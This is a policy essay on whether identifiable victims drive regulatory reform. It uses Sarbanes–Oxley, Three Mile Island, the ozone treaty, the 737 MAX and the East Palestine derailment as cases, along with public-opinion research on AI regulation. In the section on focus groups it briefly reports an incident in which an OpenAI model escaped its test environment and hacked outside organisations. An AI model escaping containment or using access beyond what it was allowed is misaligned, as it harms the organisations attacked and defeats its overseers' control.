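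Opening a fact sheet, donating and releasing relief money are all much easier than voting on an AI bill. A legislator who opens a fact sheet has promised nothing, and the donors in Pennsylvania could lose at most $5. For most of the period that Eisensee and Strömberg studied, an ambassador who declared a disaster could initially release up to $25,000 without asking Congress and without any industry lobbying against it. A vote on an AI bill goes on the record, may anger political donors or party leaders, and achieves nothing unless a majority votes the same way. The three outcomes belong to the early stage of reform, when people notice a problem, so they are weak evidence about the later stage, when organised opponents are most active.

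Experiments with legislators can get closer to actual votes. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, gave about 75 legislators four randomly chosen briefings each, and looked at how the information changed their positions on the bills. The experiment didn't test the effect of a victim's account, but a researcher could use the same design to do so by including an account in some briefings and leaving it out of others.

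### Whether real AI incidents change opinion

The most direct way to study the public's response would be to test whether support for regulation rises more after an actual AI harm than after a prediction of one, but much of the recent research addresses slightly different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about different subjects, such as jobs and extinction, rather than comparing actual with predicted harm, and many of the job losses that people worry about are predictions too. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but they studied AI's economic effects and why the subject had not yet polarised voters.

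Personal experience may also change political views less than campaigners expect. In one field experiment, researchers hired more than 1,500 American workers for online tasks and gave some an algorithm as a boss and others a human. They also varied whether the boss assigned people work they wanted. They found no evidence that having an algorithm as a boss changed workers' support for using AI in public policy. But an unwanted task is a mild harm, and the result may not apply to someone who has lost a job or a child.

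The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from two rounds of focus groups that the messaging firm Engagious held in late July and mid-August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

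For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of one of that summer's containment failures, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what had sounded like conjecture in July seemed real in August. In the extended formula for AI, the incident raised q, people's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, even though it had no named victim.

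The comparison is weaker than an experiment because the firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script, replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. The summary gives no figures for the size of the shift. Another of its findings matters more for legislation. In the first round, participants already supported six specific measures, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident made the danger more believable to people who mostly wanted the rules anyway.

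Polling suggests that public support for controls on AI was already high before the summer's incidents. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June, in which 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems and only 16 per cent wanted federal law to override the states' AI laws. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and it made respondents choose between two approaches, which can make opinions look firmer than they are. Even so, with support this high, neither a near miss nor a named victim could have added much to it. Either might still persuade more of these voters to act on their opinion, which takes more effort than answering a poll.

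## What Enron's victims did for the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

At the end of January 2002, a group of former Enron employees rode a bus to Washington to ask Congress for help. They had lost their jobs eight weeks earlier, and many had also lost their retirement savings. Sheila Jackson Lee, a congresswoman from Houston, and the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson arranged a meeting where the employees told their stories to Senator Joseph Lieberman. Outsiders did some of the work of organising the employees, as Coffee's theory predicts.

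Six months later, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The bill made little progress for much of that time, and the final text had little to do with retirement savings, so the order of events is weak evidence that the employees' losses produced the law.

### What Enron and WorldCom cost, and whom

Most of the employees' losses came through the company's 401(k) plan, an American retirement account in which workers invest part of their pay and bear the risk. Enron matched employees' contributions with its own shares, which they could not sell until they turned 50, and its managers urged them to buy more. *The Enron Bankruptcy and Employer Stock in Retirement Plans* (Purcell, 2002) reported that Enron stock made up 62 per cent of the plan's assets at the end of 2000.

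In *Retirement Insecurity* (2002), the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' record of a hearing on 5 February, Senator Susan Collins estimated that 15,000 employees had lost $1.3 billion from Enron's retirement plan, an average of about $87,000 each. Deborah Perrotta, a former administrative assistant, testified that Enron dismissed about 4,500 people in Houston the day after it filed for bankruptcy. She said that company policy entitled them to about $150 million in severance and holiday pay, but that many got a cheque for $4,500 before tax.

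Other estimates are hard to reconcile with Collins's. William Miller, a union official at Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility that Enron owned, guessed that employees and retirees there had lost more than $800 million. Perrotta cited a poll in which just 482 former employees and shareholders reported losing a combined $363 million. Some of the difference probably comes from whether people measured their losses from the share price's peak or from a later date.

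Outside investors lost far more than employees did. Senator Byron Dorgan said at a hearing on 18 December 2001 that more than $60 billion in value had disappeared within months (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *An Overview of the Enron Collapse*, 2005). The loss in the employees' plan was about 2 per cent of that. Many of the outside investors could absorb their losses. Hawaii's pension system for state employees, for example, lost $11.3 million, a small percentage of its investments. The bankruptcy therefore produced concentrated victims in Houston and Portland and diffuse harm elsewhere.

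WorldCom, a telephone company, announced on 25 June 2002 that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. Its shares had traded above $60 in 1999 and were soon worth pennies. The company said it would lay off 17,000 people, and on 21 July it filed for a bankruptcy even larger than Enron's. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists WorldCom, Global Crossing and Qwest among the other companies whose employees' retirement accounts shrank when the share price plunged.

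### What the employees told Congress

Janice Farmer, who had retired from Enron a year earlier, told the December hearing that nearly $700,000 in Enron stock had shrunk to a cheque for $4,000. She was living on a pension of $63 a month from another company. Charles Prestwood, who had spent 33 years in the gas business, had lost almost all of his $1.3 million. Mary Bain Pearson, a 70-year-old Latin teacher, had bought shares to pay for her care if she fell ill, and some for her ten-year-old granddaughter.

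Farmer and Prestwood complained mainly that executives had praised the shares while selling their own, and that the plan had frozen employees' accounts as the price collapsed. The freeze happened because Enron was changing the plan's administrator. When Farmer rang in late October to sell her shares, she learned that she could not.

In February 2002, Senator Collins said a Senate hearing would show "the human face of the Enron debacle". Miller read out the names of union members and the amount each had lost, up to $985,000. Perrotta, who had lost $40,000, explained that her daughter would now have to pay for her own wedding, and Senator Lieberman told her to take her time. Two days later, the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions held a hearing on the same losses, *Protecting the Pensions of Working Americans* (2002).

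Some witnesses asked for particular laws. Perrotta wanted companies to insure any of their own stock that they put into employees' retirement accounts. She also wanted workers to have a stronger claim on a bankrupt employer's assets, because the banks had priority over them. Prestwood hoped for laws that would put every company "on the same page on keeping books", which was closer to what Congress eventually did.

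Six months after their first appearance, Janice Farmer and Charles Prestwood were still telling the same story. On 19 June 2002, Farmer told the Senate Judiciary Committee that she hoped to be "a voice for all Enron employees" (Farmer 2002, *Testimony of Ms. Janice Farmer*), and Prestwood again described how executives had promoted the stock (Prestwood 2002, *Testimony of Mr. Charles Priestwood*). By then Congress had held dozens of hearings on Enron but had sent the president no bill on accounting or pensions.

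### Eight months from bankruptcy to law

| Date | In Congress | In the companies and markets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2001 | | Enron files for bankruptcy |
| December 2001 | First hearings on Enron | |
| 14 February 2002 | Michael Oxley introduces a bill in the House | |
| 24 April | House passes Oxley's bill, 334–90 | Share prices fall sharply from this month on |
| 18 June | Senate Banking Committee approves Paul Sarbanes's bill, 17–4 | |
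| 25 June | | WorldCom admits overstating its earnings |
| 15 July | Senate passes Sarbanes's bill, 97–0 | |
| 21 July | | WorldCom files for bankruptcy |
| 23 July | | S&P 500 reaches its low for the summer |
| 25 July | House (423–3) and Senate (99–0) pass the final text | |
| 30 July | President Bush signs the Act | |

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005), by the Yale professor Roberta Romano, a critic of the law, gives the fullest account of these months. According to the paper, the House acted first. Republicans controlled it, and Oxley's bill was mild enough for the accounting profession to support. The bill set up a new regulator for auditors but left the details to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market. It also stopped auditors from selling two more kinds of service to the companies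 they audited, a change the profession had stopped resisting. The House debated the bill for one day.

Democrats controlled the Senate by one vote, and Sarbanes, who chaired the Banking Committee, wanted a stricter law. It took him until the end of May to draft a bill that all the committee's Democrats would accept. Republicans on the committee then delayed it by proposing more than 100 amendments. Sarbanes won over Michael Enzi, the only accountant in the Senate, by agreeing that accountants could hold up to two seats on the new regulator's board, and Enzi brought other Republicans with him.

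The bill still seemed unlikely to get much further. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, was trying to schedule a vote after the August recess, and in early June the bill's opponents were saying that Enron's moment had passed. After WorldCom's announcement, Daschle predicted 80 votes for the bill and moved the debate up to July. Phil Gramm, the senior Republican on the Banking Committee and an opponent of the bill, did not try to keep it off the floor. Jon Corzine, another committee member, said the bill would have lost momentum without WorldCom and the other scandals that followed Enron.

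### Why the Senate acted in July

Romano's first explanation is the fall in the stock market. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost more than a third of its value in the year to 23 July. It reached its low on the second trading day after WorldCom's bankruptcy, and negotiators from the two houses reported the final text the next day. Several senators cited falling share prices as a reason to act. On 10 July, Harry Reid pointed out that the market had dropped almost 300 points that day.

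Elections were also due in November. Democrats had made corporate fraud a campaign issue, and Republicans worried that voters would think them soft on it. Between January and July, the main television networks' evening news carried 471 stories about corporate scandals, compared with 52 in the same months of 2001. House Democrats had faced a similar problem in April, when many voted for a bill they considered weak, because opposing it would have been hard to explain.

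Meanwhile, the lobby that usually opposed such laws had collapsed. A legal newspaper reported that the accounting industry's lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit". Other businesses were divided. The Business Roundtable, representing large corporations, supported the Senate bill, while the Chamber of Commerce, most of whose members are small firms, opposed it. Romano suggests that small firms expected compliance to cost them relatively more, and that large ones may have wanted to distance themselves from the companies in the scandals.

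Finally, proposals for reform already existed when Enron collapsed. Arthur Levitt chaired the SEC in the 1990s and tried in 2000 to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. He argued that an auditor who earns large consulting fees from a company has a reason not to challenge its accounts. The accountants defeated most of his plan with help from both parties in Congress. After Enron, Levitt and his former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, offered the same ideas to the Democrats who were drafting the new law. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had the conflict of interest Levitt had described, having earned $25 million from the company for auditing and $27 million for consulting in one year. Senator Paul Wellstone said that Levitt's solution "looked a lot like what is in this bill".

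Romano calls Levitt a textbook policy entrepreneur, and the episode closely follows Kingdon's account, in which a proposal is ready before the problem that gets it adopted. But some of Romano's four explanations account for the timing better than others. Share prices had been falling steeply since April without getting the Senate to act, everyone already knew the election date, and Levitt's proposals had been available throughout. Then, in the last week of June, WorldCom became the second enormous company found to have falsified its accounts, and the bill's opponents stopped fighting. Earlier scandals at Adelphia, Global Crossing and Tyco had not had that effect, so the size of WorldCom's fraud probably mattered.

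Historical evidence supports Romano's emphasis on the market. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, Banner found that most major new securities laws over three centuries of English and American history came right after crashes. He argues that people have always suspected traders of cheating, but in good times too many people are making money to want restrictions. When prices fall, much of that opposition disappears. Writing in 1997 for a conference on computers and the stock market, Banner predicted that a crash, rather than new technology, would be the most likely cause of new rules. Sarbanes–Oxley was passed five years later, after a crash.

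Banner calls his finding a trend and not a rule, since some crashes led to no law and legislators sometimes acted without one. His finding also doesn't separate the effect of falling prices from that of the scandals they tend to expose. Hail's *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* describes a study of scandals that used more than 2,000 episodes in 26 countries since 1800. It found that scandals tend to precede regulation, which in turn tends to precede further scandals. Neither Banner nor Hail compares scandals that ruined particular people with scandals that did not.

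### The case for the victims

Many people would say Romano's account gives too little weight to the victims. In their view, people get angry about a retired pipeline worker who lost $1.3 million while his bosses sold their shares, not about a fall in the S&P 500 by itself. Without such victims, they would argue, Enron would have been a complicated story about shell companies, and politicians would have had less reason to fear being called soft on corporate crime.

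There is some evidence that public anger at wrongdoers, and not just the size of the losses, drove the Act. Investors lost a great deal when technology shares crashed in 2000, but Congress responded with nothing like Sarbanes–Oxley, so large losses weren't enough without somebody to blame. The public turned against business during the scandals. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they had a lot of confidence in big business fell from 28 per cent in June 2001 to 20 per cent in June 2002, the lowest in more than a decade. In the July debate, more senators raised longer prison sentences than any other subject (23 of the 53 speakers), which looks more like a response to anger than to worry about the economy.

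Employees like Farmer may also have shown other people what could happen to them. Lieberman told the February hearing that 42 million Americans had 401(k) accounts and that Enron had made many of them anxious about their own. At Procter & Gamble, nearly 95 per cent of the plan's assets were in the company's own stock, so its employees were already running a similar risk. In terms of the formula for AI, the Enron employees' losses raised q, the estimated probability of a disaster, for millions of people who had not yet lost anything.

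None of this evidence separates the public's reaction to the victims from its reaction to the fraud. A voter could be furious with Enron's executives for lying without having heard of Farmer or Prestwood. The Gallup figures also can't separate either reaction from the effect of falling share prices. Romano points out that confidence in big business has tended to rise and fall with the stock market.

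### What the victims received

Sarbanes–Oxley mainly concerns auditors and executives. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies, and barred those firms from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients. A listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its accounts, and the directors who supervise the audit must be independent of management. The Act also banned most company loans to executives, protected whistleblowers and lengthened prison sentences for fraud.

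The ideas came mostly from officials. Levitt had campaigned for the consulting ban, and a congressional committee had considered the question as early as the 1970s. Levitt's successor at the SEC, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new regulator for auditors, though not in the form the Senate chose. Turner suggested that executives certify their accounts, and Bush announced a similar plan a week later. An amendment by Senator Charles Schumer added the ban on loans to the bill on 12 July, three days after Bush criticised such loans in a speech. The Senate accepted it without debate.

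Two parts of the Act dealt directly with what had happened to investors and employees. One, the Fair Fund provision, lets the SEC pay fines for securities fraud to the investors whom the fraud harmed. Before 2002, those fines went to the Treasury. In a 2006 case about WorldCom, a federal appeals court confirmed that the SEC could favour investors who had recovered less in the company's bankruptcy. A Fair Fund can return part of a shareholder's loss, but it doesn't compensate employees for lost jobs or unpaid severance.

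The other part covers blackouts, the periods when a retirement plan freezes its members' accounts. Companies must now normally give employees 30 days' notice of a blackout. While it lasts, directors and senior executives may not trade company shares that they received through their jobs. These rules addressed one of the employees' most bitter complaints, but they would not have saved most of the employees' money. Miller gave the price of an Enron share as $81.38 on 25 January 2001. According to Perrotta, employees in Houston could no longer sell after 26 October, when the price was $15.40. By then the shares had lost more than four-fifths of their January value. Miller insisted that accounts in Portland had frozen a month earlier, when the price was about $25, but even then the shares had lost more than two-thirds.

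Lieberman thought the larger problem was that employees had too much of their savings in a single company. Sarbanes–Oxley left that problem to a separate pension bill. *Employer Stock in Retirement Plans* (Purcell, 2003) notes that members of Congress introduced numerous bills to protect workers from losses on their employer's stock. The House passed one in April 2002, the same month it passed Oxley's accounting bill, and two Senate committees approved competing versions. The full Senate never voted on either version, and the bills expired when that Congress ended.

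Part of the trouble was that the parties disagreed over who should give employees investment advice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Post-Enron Pension Reform Aims to Educate and Protect Employees* describes the Democrats' fear that the Republican plan would let unscrupulous advisers steer people into bad investments. WorldCom's collapse did not settle the disagreement, even though its employees had also lost retirement savings.

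Employees had to wait for the Pension Protection Act of August 2006, more than four and a half years after Enron's bankruptcy. Most of that law dealt with a different problem, the shortage of money in traditional pension funds, which had become urgent after several steel companies and airlines left their pension debts to the federal insurer. It also gave workers with three years' service the right to sell shares that their employer had contributed to their 401(k) accounts, which is close to what Bush had proposed in February 2002.

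Even this right might have done little for Enron's employees. Collins had heard that employees themselves had bought about 89 per cent of the Enron stock in the plan. They had been free to sell those shares until the freeze. Prestwood told senators that nobody wants to get off a winning horse, and many employees kept their shares because they trusted the company.

Pension reform had also been slow the last time a company's failure prompted it. Collins reminded the February hearing that the collapse of the carmaker Studebaker in the 1960s had left thousands of workers without pensions and had eventually led to the main federal pension law, which passed in 1974. In both cases the victims were easy to identify and had lost a great deal, but they waited years for the reform that dealt with their own loss.

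### Whether the law needed them

Enron's victims were not enough to get Sarbanes–Oxley passed in the first half of 2002. Senators had heard from them in December and February, and newspapers had covered them widely, but Sarbanes's bill did not reach the Senate floor until after the WorldCom scandal. By then the debate was mostly about the fall in the whole stock market, a loss Sarbanes later put in the trillions of dollars. Millions of shareholders bore that loss, most of them through a retirement account or a fund. The loss was diffuse, in that no single event had ruined most of them, but it was easier to see than most diffuse harm because every account statement showed the amount.

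WorldCom also had concentrated victims, including the thousands of people it laid off. But the Senate voted only 20 days after the company's announcement, which left the victims little time to organise or testify as Enron's employees had done. Any influence they had would therefore have come through news reports.

A defender of the claim can reply that the Senate could act so quickly in July only because Enron had already led Congress to draft legislation. The House had passed a bill, and the Senate Banking Committee had approved a stricter one a week before WorldCom's announcement. Without Enron, Daschle would have had no draft to bring forward, and Levitt would have remained a retired official whose proposal had been defeated. Eight months is also fast for a major law. On this view, the spring of 2002 should not count as a failure, because the bill was going through the bargaining that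 any contested law requires.

This reply is persuasive about Enron's role, but less so about the role of its victims, because the scandal also involved a huge fraud, a disgraced auditor and a company with close ties to politicians, any of which might have led to hearings. Romano gives an example of how loosely Congress's response could match the harm. A campaign finance law that had stalled before the scandal passed in March 2002, within four months of the bankruptcy. Supporters used Enron as an argument for it, although the company's political donations had not caused its collapse. The law did nothing for Enron's employees, and the bill on their pensions was still in committee at the time.

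Without WorldCom, Congress might have passed something close to the House bill later in 2002, with a weaker regulator and fewer limits on consulting, or it might have passed nothing. If the first guess is right, Enron alone could have produced a modest law, and WorldCom and the falling market made it strict. If the second is right, a scandal with thousands of concentrated victims was not enough to produce even a modest law. Corzine's remark about lost momentum supports the second guess, but he made it in mid-July, when attention was on WorldCom.

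The case is therefore poor evidence that reform needs victims. It fits better with the weaker claim that victims make a law more likely, and it clearly supports the view that they don't determine the law's content. Sarbanes–Oxley also followed a stock market crash, a second scandal of the same kind and a sudden silence from the industry's lobbyists, none of which was present when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. If no law followed the dismissal, the lack of ruined employees is only one of several possible reasons.

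### Whether it was a good law

Romano mainly argues that Congress passed bad rules because it was in a hurry. She examines four of them: independent audit committees, the limits on consulting, the ban on loans and the certification of accounts. She reads most of the research as suggesting that these rules would do little for investors. Loans, for instance, often helped executives buy shares in their own company, which gave them a stronger interest in its success. The two studies she found on certification had mixed results.

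Her evidence about Congress is harder to dispute. The House and Senate committees that handled the bills heard 63 witnesses at 17 hearings, and only five mentioned any data on whether consulting harms audits. Only one witness who supported tighter limits on consulting acknowledged that there were findings against them. On the Senate floor, few members discussed the rules on loans, certification or audit committees, and most who did only listed the bill's contents. Gramm complained to a reporter that it was "hard to argue logic in a feeding frenzy".

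Romano also argues that the costs fell most heavily on small companies. In one survey, companies with over $5 billion in annual revenue expected to spend $2.9 million on outside help to meet the rules on internal financial controls, and companies with under $25 million expected to spend $222,200. Relative to those revenue thresholds, the small companies expected to spend about 15 times as much. But only ten small companies answered the survey, and Romano advises caution about it.

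Her account resembles a theory that *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) calls popular, in which opportunistic activists push Congress to act during crises that neither they nor the legislators fully understand. The article also describes a rival theory, in which entrenched interest groups design financial laws to suit themselves. The rival theory does not fit Sarbanes–Oxley well, because the accountants were the most entrenched group involved and they lost.

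A defender of the law could cite Romano's own history. If the law's main ideas had been circulating for years, some since the 1970s, Congress was choosing among familiar proposals rather than inventing them in a panic. The SEC had taken public comments on the consulting limits only two years earlier. The research was also mixed, since Turner gave the Senate a study that found more earnings manipulation at companies that bought consulting from their auditors. Under Levitt, the SEC had argued that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear". That argument is weak against contrary evidence but reasonable where evidence is thin, because an audit corrupted by consulting fees may never come to light.

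A defender can also doubt that a calmer Congress would have acted soon. The accountants had beaten Levitt in 2000, when there was no urgency, and Coffee's theory implies that they would have kept winning until the next crash. Romano would answer that no law is better than a bad one, so the disagreement is about whether these rules were worth their cost. Congress later accepted part of her argument about small companies. The JOBS Act of 2012 exempted many newly listed companies from some of the auditing requirements for up to five years, but left the main duties of large companies in place.

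## Reforms without victims, and victims without reform

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, another major law on company accounts, in 1977, 25 years before Sarbanes–Oxley. It followed a scandal in which hardly any Americans could point to a loss. The act makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. It also requires listed companies to keep accurate books and to have internal accounting controls, the checks that stop staff from spending company money without permission or a record.

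The scandal grew out of Watergate. Prosecutors found that companies had donated illegally to President Nixon's re-election campaign, and the SEC investigated how they had hidden the money from shareholders. It discovered secret funds, some of which had also paid for bribes abroad. When the SEC encouraged other companies to come forward, more than 400 admitted to questionable payments worth over $300 million. Lockheed, an aircraft maker that had needed a federal loan guarantee to survive, had paid millions to win orders in Japan. A former Japanese prime minister went on trial for taking its money.

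The bribes did cost people something. Foreign taxpayers probably overpaid for aircraft, rival manufacturers lost orders, and shareholders did not know what their money was buying. But few of them could have said how much they lost. The SEC reported its findings to the Senate in May 1976, and President Jimmy Carter signed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act 19 months later.

The Act is a strong counterexample to the claim that major reform cannot happen without concentrated victims. It binds private companies, and executives can go to prison for breaking it. Bribery did not cause the crash of 1973 and 1974, when American share prices fell by nearly half, and the market had turned upward three years before the Act passed. The Act is therefore not a clear case of Banner's finding that securities laws follow crashes. The government brought few cases under the Act for its first 25 years, which is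 a fair criticism of the law's effect but doesn't explain how it passed. Enforcement later became much tougher, until President Trump paused it in February 2025. The Justice Department resumed it that June on narrower terms.

### Three Mile Island, the ozone layer and tainted meat

On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and confused operators let part of a reactor core melt at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier, so the public was already interested in the subject. About 140,000 people temporarily left their homes. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. Residents and businesses later won a $25 million settlement, mostly for economic losses,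 but the accident did far less harm than a full meltdown could have.

The commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It made plants retrain their operators, improve their control rooms and prepare for evacuations, and it stationed its own inspectors at every plant. It already had the power to do most of this. In June 1980, 15 months after the accident, Congress passed a law directing the commission to set standards for emergency plans. The case is therefore good evidence that a near miss can change how an industry operates, but weaker evidence that it can get a major bill through Congress. The commission's rules also lasted, although in May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations and license reactors faster.

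No identifiable victims drove the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The American government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and 28 months later 24 countries and the European Community signed the treaty. The Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that without controls, ozone loss could eventually cause more than three million skin cancer deaths in the United States. In Schelling's terms these were statistical deaths, because no patient could have shown that CFCs caused their tumour.

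The cheap substitutes that many people credit for the treaty's success were partly a result of the expected rules. DuPont, the largest producer, came round to supporting international limits in 1986, before the main substitutes were ready. It had cut back its research around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and now said it could have alternatives in about five years if there was a market for them. American producers had another reason to support a treaty, since it would hold their foreign rivals to the same limits. The treaty started modestly, by halving production of the main CFCs over about a decade. In 1990, when replacements were closer, governments agreed to a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

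Tainted meat made people ill, but they fit the definition of concentrated victims badly. A family with food poisoning could seldom trace it to a particular packer. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published as a book in February 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and its readers were mostly disgusted by what they might have been eating. Four months after it was published, Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act, which put federal inspectors in the plants, and the Pure Food and Drug Act, which banned false labels.

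The packing workers, whom Sinclair had written the book to help, had the clearest losses, but neither Act did anything about their wages or injuries. The large packers first opposed inspection and then supported it, because they were losing customers and inspection would restore confidence in their products. They also got Congress to make taxpayers pay for the inspectors.

### Steamboats and the 737 MAX

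Some laws did quickly follow disasters whose victims could be named and counted. On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law about ten weeks later. The law required inspections but didn't define what counted as safe, and local judges chose the inspectors. Many inspectors knew little about boilers, since most people who did had a financial stake in the business.

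Serious accidents continued for 14 years before Congress tried again. The *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River on 28 July 1852 after racing a rival boat, and at least 70 people died. The new law came 33 days later. It specified which materials boilermakers could use, required pressure tests, and made pilots and engineers get licences. Nobody is likely to have worked out rules this technical in a month, so this was probably another case where a proposal existed before the disaster that got it passed.

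The worst accident had the slowest response. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Over 1,700 died by one estimate, more than ten times as many as on the *Moselle*. Congress took almost six years to pass the 1871 law that set up a national inspection service. The explosion came the day after soldiers killed Abraham Lincoln's assassin, so it competed with other news, like the Indian storm that the networks ignored. The *Sultana* had also sailed with a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers despite the existing law, so the need for a new one was less obvious.

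The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the modern case in which victims did the most to bring about a law. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Less than four weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law that gave aircraft makers more say in certifying their own planes.

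The bereaved families organised, although they were strangers from dozens of countries. Paul Njoroge, who had lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law, testified to a House committee in July 2019. That October, relatives held up photographs of the dead behind Boeing's chief executive as he answered senators' questions. Michael Stumo and Nadia Milleron, whose daughter Samya died on the Ethiopian flight, began visiting Congress regularly. Samya's great-uncle Ralph Nader, Wilson's model of a policy entrepreneur, advised them.

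Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash, as part of a large spending bill. Manufacturers must now tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about software of this kind, and the FAA must approve the company employees who certify planes on its behalf. Many of the families had wanted the FAA to stop relying on company employees altogether. The Act also set a two-year deadline after which new aircraft would need modern cockpit alert systems. In December 2022, Congress lifted the deadline for two more versions of the MAX over objections from some of the families, though it required Boeing to add other safety features.

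The families kept up pressure for a strict law, but they were not the only cause. Regulators had grounded the plane for 20 months, so Boeing was in a weak position to fight Congress. The number of deaths doesn't explain the timing, because the earlier Lion Air crash killed more people and Congress did little about it. After a second crash of the same kind, it was much harder to blame the pilots or the airline. Congress also finished Sarbanes–Oxley only after a second scandal, WorldCom.

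### A derailment and a data breach

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing* reports that 38 cars derailed, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. Days later, crews deliberately burned the toxic chemicals in five tank cars, which sent a dark cloud over the town. *The Railway Safety Act of 2026*, the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill that followed, says the train had passed three trackside heat detectors, which showed the bearing getting hotter each time. Company policy did not require the crew to stop until it was too late, and no federal rule required detectors.

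The town's residents are easy to identify, and their losses came from a single event. In *After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain*, Hurt (2026) interviewed Jami Wallace, who has nearly 50 close relatives within a mile of the derailment and has counted more than 60 friends and locals with cancer. Nobody has proved that the derailment caused these illnesses, although a pilot study found unusually high inflammation in residents' blood five months later. Norfolk Southern agreed to a $600 million settlement, but payouts have been delayed and reportedly disappointing. Residents are therefore concentrated victims of the evacuation and the pollution, but the extent of the harm to their health, which could be their largest loss, is still disputed.

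Forty-six days after the derailment, Chris Deluzio, a Democratic congressman whose Pennsylvania district is just across the state line, introduced the Railway Safety Act with Republican support. JD Vance and Sherrod Brown, Ohio's two senators, had introduced similar legislation in the Senate. *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His ‘Railway Safety Act’ Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill*, from Deluzio's office, sets out what the 2026 version would do. Railways would need at least two crew members on each train and heat detectors every 15 miles on average, compared with about every 25 now. They would also have to tell states what hazardous cargo was passing through, and would face higher fines for breaking safety laws.

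The railways fought the bill, and it expired with that Congress at the start of 2025. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in March that three years had passed without a new safety law, even though the latest Senate version had eight sponsors from both parties. The industry's main objection is cost. In a May statement that Hurt quotes, the head of its trade association said the House package contained "extraneous mandates under the veil of safety" that would raise costs across the freight network and supply chain with no proven safety benefit.

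The bill advanced in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with any new harm. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that House Republicans left it out of their draft highway bill on 17 May. Unions want the two-person crews, and President Trump, who wanted union support in the midterm elections, publicly backed the bill that week. On 21 May a House committee voted 54–11 to add it to the highway bill.

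But the highway bill then stalled. In July the administration asked Congress to attach the rail measure to either the full bill or a temporary extension of existing programmes. *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reported that Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the Senate committees responsible, was inclined not to attach it to an extension. According to *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup* (Jeans-Gail, 2026), Congress passed an extension lasting until 11 December, which the president signed on 2 September.

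By 6 November, the full House had neither debated nor voted on the highway bill. Davis thought a vote unlikely in the fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress (*Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, 2026). Davis works for a campaign group that dislikes the bill for other reasons and wants it to die. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the House committee from January, wants to use the bill as the starting point for next year's negotiations, so the rail provisions may survive. In Ohio, the Morning Journal complained in October that politicians had "sat on their hands", and found only a narrow new bill to raise rail inspectors' pay to welcome (*Rail safety reform should not be a matter of partisan politics*, 2026).

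Regulators have made some of these changes without Congress. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required two-person crews on most trains, a rule it had proposed before the derailment. A later administration can repeal a rule more easily than a law, which is one reason the unions still want the bill.

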